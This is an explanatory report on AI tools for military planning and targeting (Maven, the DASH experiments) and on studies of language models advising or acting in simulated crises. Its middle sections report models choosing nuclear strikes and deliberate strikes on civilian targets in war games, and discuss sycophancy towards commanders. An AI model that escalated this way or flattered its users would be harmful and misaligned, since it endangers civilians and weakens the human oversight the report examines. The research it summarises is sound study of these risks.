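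Language models can draft a plan without any special training. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a system from the US Army's research laboratory that puts excerpts from doctrine and expert knowledge into the model's prompt, along with the mission in text and images. The system produces initial plans within seconds and revises them in response to the commander's comments. The paper compares it with a human expert and reinforcement-learning algorithms in a militarised version of StarCraft II. A game can reasonably test whether a plan coordinates its units, but it gives little evidence of whether the plan would succeed despite exhausted troops or bad intelligence.

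The Korean design combines several of these methods, using simple rules for basic terrain analysis and learned models for the enemy map and the simulation. Park and colleagues believe current AI can generate every possible option if it has good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. Their example is a single battalion trying to take a hill and a road. They acknowledge that the problem becomes much more complex for larger units, so their claim seems doubtful for a division.

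Maven's method is less clear. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said that a senior defence official had described how Maven develops courses of action. A tool called Target Workbench helps staff choose the weapon for each target and the order in which to fire, which is a narrower task than planning a campaign.

### Simulating the plans

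The software then plays each candidate plan against the expected enemy plan. At the operational level, simulations usually represent whole units as symbols on a grid, each with one number for its combat power. If a battalion worth 90 points attacks a company worth 30, the program might look up the normal duration and losses for an attack with a three-to-one advantage. It ignores anything the number doesn't reflect, such as the battalion having gone two days without sleep. Some research models do include morale, leadership and training.

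Park and colleagues consider today's rule-based simulations too simple and would replace them with AI trained on historical battles and on plans that experts judged best. The AI might be faster and more realistic, but it would also learn the experts' preferences. Their design tests friendly plans against only the most likely enemy plan, whereas a human staff also tests them against the most dangerous one. A plan could therefore rank first even though it would fail badly against a less likely attack.

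AI-based wargaming is still mostly in the future. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a top Air Force official expects AI to transform wargames in the coming years.

### How the weights decide

Suppose the division's software has two plans left. Plan A is to fight across the bridge, and Plan B is to cross upstream at night. The software scores each plan from 0 to 10 on speed, own losses and civilian risk. Higher is always better, so a high score on civilian risk means the plan endangers few civilians. The software then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each plan.

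| | Speed | Own losses | Civilian risk | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| **Plan B** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

With the first set of weights, Plan A's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.8, and it wins narrowly. With the second set, Plan B wins easily. The enemy, the river and the town are the same in both cases. The only difference is how much speed is worth compared with the lives of soldiers and civilians, which is for the commander to decide. If an engineer set the weights a year earlier, the engineer made that decision, possibly without realising it, and the commander may see only that the software recommends Plan A.

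It would help to show the commander the weight at which the ranking changes. If the other two weights stay equal, Plan A wins only when speed has more than four-sevenths (about 57 per cent) of the total weight. The commander may have no opinion on whether the right weight is 0.5 or 0.6, but can probably say whether speed matters more today than both kinds of loss together.

The scoring scale contains similar judgements, such as someone's decision that the danger to the town under Plan A deserves a 3 rather than a 1. Because the software adds up the scores, a high enough score for speed can offset almost any harm. A rule that rejected every plan scoring below 4 on civilian risk would have eliminated Plan A before the software calculated a total.

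In published descriptions of real tools, civilian harm plays little part in ranking plans. Park and colleagues map hospitals and cultural sites at an early stage, but the criteria they name for comparing plans are probability of success, damage rates and reliability. According to CSIS, Maven displays civilian populations on the same interface as its strike options, but none of the known ranking criteria concerns harm to civilians. Staff can still assess civilian harm separately, as the targeting cycle requires, but they do so after the software has put an option at the top of the list.

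The last step is to present the result to the commander. Park and colleagues want the display to explain each estimate and show in which phases of the battle a plan gains or loses its advantage. They consider this essential for judging whether the recommended plan is the best one. The commander also needs to see which enemy units are guesses, which is impossible if the final briefing slide draws every unit with a solid line.

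### The DASH experiments

The most informative public tests of planning software are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, company teams and a military team spent about two weeks building tools for one part of air battle management, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of human crews. Many of the published figures come from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer at the Air Force wing that helped run the experiments, so the Air Force chose to release them.

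| | Task | People without the tools | Results with the tools | Quality of the tools' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DASH 1** | Identify possible actions, from attack to rescue | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid answers | Error rate similar to humans' |
| **DASH 2** | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Disputed; 70 per cent valid in one case |
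| **DASH 3** | Build courses of action across air, sea, space and cyber | About 19 minutes; 48 per cent workable | Under a minute | 97 per cent workable for the best tool |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Because they always used the software second, practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not a sevenfold gain in speed.

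Official accounts of DASH 2 disagree about how well the software performed. Henley describes its accuracy as "on par with human performance" in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. But Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude called the errors subtle. For example, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

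Both accounts could be true if the human crews made just as many mistakes, but the Air Force has not released the crews' error rate for DASH 2. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* attributes the software's mistakes to hallucination, in which a model invents facts. Choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day is an omission, because the software did not account for the clouds. An officer would notice an invented aircraft more easily than an unsuitable sensor.

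An AI tool can produce more options than an officer may have time to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At the 70 per cent validity that Henley reports for one case, 90 of those 300 would be faulty, although Henley adds that a single adjustment would have raised validity above 90 per cent. Checking all 300 at one minute each would take an officer five hours. In practice the officer would look only at the top few, so their quality matters much more than the average, but the Air Force hasn't reported how good the top few were.

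DASH 3 produced the most striking result, but Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* also reports several limitations. As in the rest of the series, the simulation could not fully include weather, so human operators added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said the software was "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves almost two minutes, and the reported time was less than one.

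In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund acknowledged that the organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the crews often forgot or misremembered it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted all the narrative text into a form its software could use.

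The tool that reached 97 per cent was therefore the best of several, had carefully prepared data, and was compared with typical crews working outside their speciality. An experienced joint staff would probably do better than 48 per cent. Still, commanders in a real war also have to absorb unfamiliar information quickly, so the software's advantage at this is useful. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, gave a more modest assessment, calling some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

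Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software performed each step with 97 per cent reliability, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors.

In May 2026 the Air Force began to connect the steps in its MASH experiment, which used separate tools to identify possible actions, match weapons to them and build full courses of action. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain as saying that the software let the team complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. No error rate has been published. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way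 and that early trends were similar to those in the previous experiments.

A later DASH moved towards problems with no perfect answer, in which operators have to weigh trade-offs and respond to changing rules of engagement. These problems are closer to what senior commanders face, but harder to grade. Evaluators can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a gain was worth the risk. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or quality in this DASH.

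### How accurate is Maven's detection?

In the DASH experiments, the organisers supplied the information about the battlefield. In a war, software has to help assemble it, and the best-known figures on its accuracy come from Maven. Maven's early models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report of about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. But Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

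The two figures may measure different things. "Accuracy" can mean the share of alerts that are correct or the share of real objects the model finds. A model that flags almost everything will find nearly every truck, but most of its alerts will be wrong.

Later figures vary with the terrain. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the rate dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, Manson told The Wire China. The models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not identify tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. Contractors then retrained them, partly on images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, and the scores recovered. In the 2024 test, which came after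 this retraining, Maven scored about 60 per cent and human analysts 84 per cent.

*Point, click, destroy* also reports that long after Maven was introduced in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, an area of 30 by 30 kilometres would contain 9,000 false detections. If the area also contained 100 enemy vehicles and the model found every one, about one alert in 90 would be genuine. Analysts can discard many false alarms by comparing them with other sources, but this takes up some of the time the software was meant to save.

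Accuracy figures also leave out benefits such as speed and coverage. In one video, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned strike, while Maven's software took less than a second. Software can also search far more ground than people can, which is one reason the Maven team found it hard to compare the two fairly. According to Manson, the team also lacked a baseline for human performance.

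Maven's developers have since collected large numbers of images of Chinese ships and have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want and a splash of water on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a detection rate for the models it used in the Iran war. The 60 per cent figure is old and probably understates how well those models work in the Middle East, where the early training data came from.

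### Why the tools fail

Data that was correct when recorded can be wrong by the time a commander acts on it. A fused map may show a three-year-old building label next to a three-minute-old drone sighting, and both look equally current unless they are dated. Kraus notes that the 18th Airborne Corps often included a time stamp with each possible target it passed to Ukraine. An outdated record has become central to the dispute over the Minab school strike. More sensors do not necessarily help, because the old entry stays on the map until somebody checks it.

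In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that algorithms also tend to become less accurate over time. This can happen even if the model itself does not change. If the enemy fits its tanks with metal cages against drones, a model trained on older pictures may stop recognising the tanks.

Maven's models failed in the Philippines and Ukraine because machine learning is reliable only in conditions like those it was trained in, according to a collection of papers on autonomy from Modern War Institute (2026). Retraining can fix this, but a single algorithm may require 10,000 accurately labelled images. The Maven team first asked military volunteers to label them, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. In the first days of a war in a new place, when commanders most want speed, few suitable images may exist. Planning models are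 even harder to train, because there have been very few wars between modern armies to learn from, compared with millions of pictures of vehicles.

An enemy can also deliberately mislead the software. If planning software expects artillery behind hills, the enemy can put dummy guns there and hide the real ones in a village. The software's estimate would then look well supported, because the observations match the doctrine. One American defence official told Manson that the United States watches China's military constantly to collect images for training AI. China presumably knows this and could keep some equipment and tactics out of the training data by hiding them until a war.

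Finally, a score can look more precise than the evidence behind it. In the river example, Plan A scored 6.8 and Plan B scored 6.6 under the first set of weights. If the software had overestimated Plan A's speed by half a point, Plan A's correct total would be 6.5, lower than Plan B's. No staff can estimate the speed of a contested river crossing that precisely, so an accurate display would show the two plans as tied.

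Probabilities are even harder to check. If software gives a plan a 73 per cent chance of success, analysts would need many similar plans with the same score, and would have to count how many succeeded, to test that estimate. Weather forecasters can do this because they make a forecast every day, but an army may fight only one battle of that kind in a generation.

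## How do language models advise in a simulated crisis?

Real wars provide few chances to test language models' advice, so researchers study it in simulated crises. When asked a single question about a crisis, the models almost never recommend using nuclear weapons but fairly often recommend threatening to use them. Their advice also depends on the model and the wording of the question, and it can change when someone asks the same question again. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how this could arise at European Command when a staff officer gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack.

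### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each game, one model ran all eight countries and chose each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model played 30 games, ten starting from an invasion, ten from a cyberattack and ten from a neutral situation.

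The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model's scores rose at first, and none had fallen significantly by the end. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. In some games, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern that would have predicted it. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2 per cent of actions, and GPT-4-Base in around 7 per cent, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." A military is unlikely to buy GPT-4-Base, which lacks safety training, but the difference between it and the other models suggests that such training has a large effect.

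Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare the models with, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did. In that study, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advised the US president on a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Each team played two moves, with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams in the same crisis, in 80 games for each version of the set-up.

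GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on eight. With so few human teams, the test could have missed real differences on those actions. In the first move, the models escalated more readily than the experts, particularly with a new AI weapon, which GPT-3.5 more often chose to have fire automatically. In the second move, after the weapon had killed Chinese militia by mistake, the differences between the models and the experts showed no clear pattern.

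The simulated teams also showed little disagreement in their discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as having a "farcical harmony". Whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff that asks a model to simulate a debate among advisers may therefore get much the same opinion from each adviser.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

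In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

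In Payne's paper, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and the same percentage involved nuclear threats. The paper's results for individual models are consistent with 20 games out of 21 in both cases. King's College London's summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95 per cent as the share with nuclear threats. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

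GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. A headquarters that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

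The rules of the game also favoured escalation. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an "accident", which always raised it by one to three steps. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents and points out that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne's paper confirms this, reporting that GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action both times and that only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

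Figures for whole games also look more alarming than figures for single decisions. According to the LessWrong critique, tactical nuclear strikes or worse made up at most 11 per cent of any model's actions. The games averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games.

A different set-up produced much more restrained play. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a game at George Mason University in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other military representatives. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. The prompt penalised escalation because it risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested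 to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and Russia specialists thought it too measured to be realistic. Wolfe considers the penalty a likely cause of the caution, but this was one game with an older model and human opponents, so it does not isolate the penalty's effect.

### Asking for advice instead of playing a game

A staff officer is more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it make a country's decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested the advice of eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which won the Thunderforge contract. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country needed advice, and asked every question five times, which produced about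 380,000 answers.

Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. These questions have no correct answer and the study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether 22 per cent is too high. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that recommend nuclear threats this often could make such threats seem more normal.

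The models' advice varied considerably with the country in the scenario. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small check of the models' reasoning, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

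Caution on one kind of question did not carry over to another. Gemini recommended against escalation in 58 per cent of answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often and refused arms-control cooperation 69 per cent of the time.

### Strikes on civilian targets

More commanders approve air strikes than advise on nuclear weapons. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the simulation by Rivera and colleagues to an air war among six fictional countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games of 14 turns, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The models could choose to strike military targets, "dual-use" targets such as power stations and railway stations, or plainly civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, which the laws of war forbid attacking deliberately.

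| Model | Games with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Each game allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama's strikes on civilian targets were only about 1.4 per cent of the possible total. That is still bad, because the options were labelled clearly enough to leave no confusion about the target. The region made no significant difference to how often the models chose such strikes.

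The dual-use strikes may be more relevant to a real headquarters. They were far more numerous, and their frequency did not differ significantly between models. A military lawyer would immediately reject a strike on a hospital, but a power station might be a lawful target, depending on its military use and the likely harm to civilians. If a model proposed 15 such strikes, the lawyer would have to make a difficult assessment of each one.

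Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty estimate, such as 5 deaths for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 early in the games to 27.7 late in them, so the models moved towards deadlier targets, whether or not they also attacked more of them. Each estimate is based on only three cases from past conflicts, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

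### What moves a model towards intervention

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) measured which facts make a model favour war. GPT-4o mini played a leader deciding whether to launch an intervention and gave a score from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). Chupilkin wrote five scenarios, such as a pre-emptive war and a humanitarian intervention, and varied seven facts in each. This gave 640 versions, and the model answered each one 100 times. The average score was 35.

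| Fact | Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Public support at home | 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited to universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths | 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
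| Window of opportunity | Stable to closing soon | +1.1 |

Together, the four drawbacks lower the score by about 29 points, only slightly more than public support raises it. Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths have the smallest effect of the four. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the figure for civilian deaths may only double while the figure for military deaths rises at least tenfold. A model that gave both equal weight would probably respond more to the larger increase.

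Chupilkin then ran one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, on four more models. The results seem too varied for Chupilkin's description of them as remarkably consistent. Average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high chance of victory added 25 points for GPT-4o mini and less than 2 for GPT-4o, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 8. Public support raised the score for all five models. It is a political fact that doesn't show whether the war is worth fighting, so a commander might reasonably leave it out of the prompt.

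### Wording

Small changes to a prompt can change the advice. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

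The wording of a prompt can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, in ten runs per setting. When they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to think through de-escalation strategies before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. A request to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 per cent, but a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent. Whoever writes a headquarters' standard prompts therefore influences the advice the model gives.

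The language a model reasons in may also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If that holds more widely, two allied staffs working in different languages could give the same model the same facts and get different recommendations.

### Inconsistency between runs

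A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the questions. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

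Agreement among all five runs is a strict test. If a model recommends crossing the river upstream in 70 per cent of runs and forcing the bridge in the rest, all five runs will agree only about 17 per cent of the time, even though it recommends one option far more often. But an officer who asks once has a 30 per cent chance of being advised to force the bridge, and cannot know that this is the less common answer.

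Users can reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature. When Elbaum and Panter lowered it from 1 to almost 0, the average escalation score fell by 48 per cent and the results varied much less. A lower temperature makes the advice more predictable but can also hide uncertainty. A model that recommends one plan 55 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent of the time might recommend the first every time once the temperature is lowered. Running the question 20 times at the higher temperature and showing the commander the split would be more useful.

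Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistent advice isn't necessarily good.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. One plausible cause is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy could be worse for a commander than random error, because advice that only repeated the commander's view would look like independent support for it.

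The war-game studies give only indirect evidence about whether a commander's stated preference changes a model's advice. A direct test would hold the facts constant and vary only that preference. One prompt would say that the general favours forcing the bridge, another would say he or she favours the night crossing, and a third would state no preference. None of the experiments described above did this. Jensen and colleagues included a local official's opinion in every arms-control question, so they could not measure its effect.

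The closest evidence on sycophancy is how strongly prompts can steer a model. When Elbaum and Panter asked for de-escalation, they got more of it. This is useful if the commander has chosen the goal, but a staff that wanted aggressive options could presumably get them the same way. Steering becomes sycophancy when the user's preference changes the model's estimate of a fact, such as the chance that the bridge assault succeeds. But models do not respond to every cue about people. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, describing the simulated players as pacifists did not change the advice.

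### From the game to the headquarters

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models show how models behave but reveal very little about how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good objection to using such games to forecast wars. It matters less to a commander deciding whether to take a model's advice, who needs to know how the model behaves. It is harder to establish whether a model behaves the same way in a headquarters as it does in a game.

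One reason for doubt is that nothing is at stake in these simulations. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, but they also named the countries after colours, so a capable model could probably identify the scenario as fictional. In Payne's game, treating the crisis as a contest for territory was sensible under the rules, but a real government would also have to live with the destruction.

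The model's assigned role also matters. Rivera and colleagues, Payne, Drinkall and Chupilkin all made the model a government or its leader. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games as a leader, but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers as an adviser. The games' greater length explains part of this gap, and their rules and accidents probably explain much of the rest. Fixed lists of options can also make a model's advice look less nuanced than it is. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and proposed cooperation with conditions in all 14.

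The simulations carried out the model's choice immediately. In a headquarters, intelligence officers, lawyers and the commander would see it first. They would catch a proposal to bomb a refugee camp, but they are less likely to notice a slight bias towards force across dozens of reasonable-looking options. Rivera and colleagues also warn that people may come to approve a model's proposals with little thought.

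Elbaum and Panter think calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because simple prompts and settings greatly reduce escalation. Their results show that the behaviour Rivera and colleagues found can be changed. But the study tested only one small model, and escalation still rose over the 14 days. It also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so some of the restraint may have been bad strategy.

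Another possible cause is the text models are trained on, which prompts may not overcome. Panda and Reddie point out that writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would learn the threats without the doubts. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024, but neither article tests it.

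The games therefore cannot show how often a military system would give bad advice. Each military system has its own prompts, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say each system needs separate testing.

### Which findings have lasted

Every generation of models, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 to GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 4.5, has shown large differences between models, sensitivity to the set-up, and variation between runs. These are the findings a commander can most safely assume will apply to a new model until tests show otherwise.

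The evidence that language models generally escalate is weaker. All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated, but GPT-5.2 mostly held back when it had no deadline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recommended no escalation. Findings about particular countries also vary between studies. In a 2025 benchmark that Elbaum and Panter summarise, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, most models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States, although the two studies measured different kinds of force.

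A model's test results are also a poor guide to how its successor will behave. Claude 2.0 was among the least escalatory models in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score for intervention in Chupilkin's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in more of Payne's games than either rival, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' tests. The tests differed, so these results don't show a clear trend, but a headquarters that updates its model should not assume that the old results still apply.

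## Do officers trust machine advice too much or too little?

Experiments so far have found more evidence of military personnel trusting machine advice too little than too much. Wrong AI advice changed West Point cadets' minds about one time in twelve, less than half as often as it changed civilians'. Trainee officers in Australia paid so little attention to AI labels that even correct ones did not measurably help them. Israeli military personnel were reluctant to follow a targeting tool's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. But none of these experiments studied senior commanders using a real system at work.

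### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They practised five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, most of which went like this:

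1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. A supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer. The screen described this teammate either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing.
3. The participant kept the first answer or switched.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so someone who always followed it would have been right only about half the time. Participants did not know this.

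People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

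Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so a high switching rate is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. The low rate among the best informed is also based on a small group, the only 25 participants who answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn defend using civilians as study participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. But in their later work with cadets, they found a large difference.

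### The West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which the picture always showed enough to find the right answer.

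| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error, modelled, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The modelled rates are about twice as high as the raw ones because they exclude trials in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. The cadets made 20 of these errors in roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, or 7.8 per cent, which is almost the same as their modelled rate. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

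The modelled rates are the right ones for a real tool, because it should be wrong much less than half the time. Suppose a targeting tool makes 1,000 recommendations, which is about the number of targets the American campaign against Iran went through every three days. If 50 of the recommendations are wrong, about 4 of those would mislead reviewers like the cadets, and about 9 would mislead reviewers like the civilians. Given the margin of error, the figure for the cadets could plausibly be from 2 to 6.

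In practice, more than 4 errors would probably get past the reviewers, because the experiment's measure counts only people who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake. Cadets got 23 per cent of their practice identifications wrong, and at that rate they would have agreed with 11 or 12 of the 50 bad recommendations from the start.

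People also tend to be less watchful with a reliable tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. When a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time fails, it might therefore mislead more than 8 per cent of reviewers.

The figures in the last row of the table appear to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, so they don't necessarily mean that both groups rejected nearly half of the good advice. Kahn and colleagues call this result algorithm aversion. The AI's advice was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' trials, and the cadets kept their answer in 229 of them. If they identified aircraft as well as they had during practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258. That leaves about 59 trials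 in which the AI offered a good correction, and the cadets rejected it in about 30, or half.

By the same estimate, the civilians, who got 52 per cent right in practice, rejected about 80 per cent of good corrections. These estimates are crude, partly because the practice rounds had no time limit. But they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

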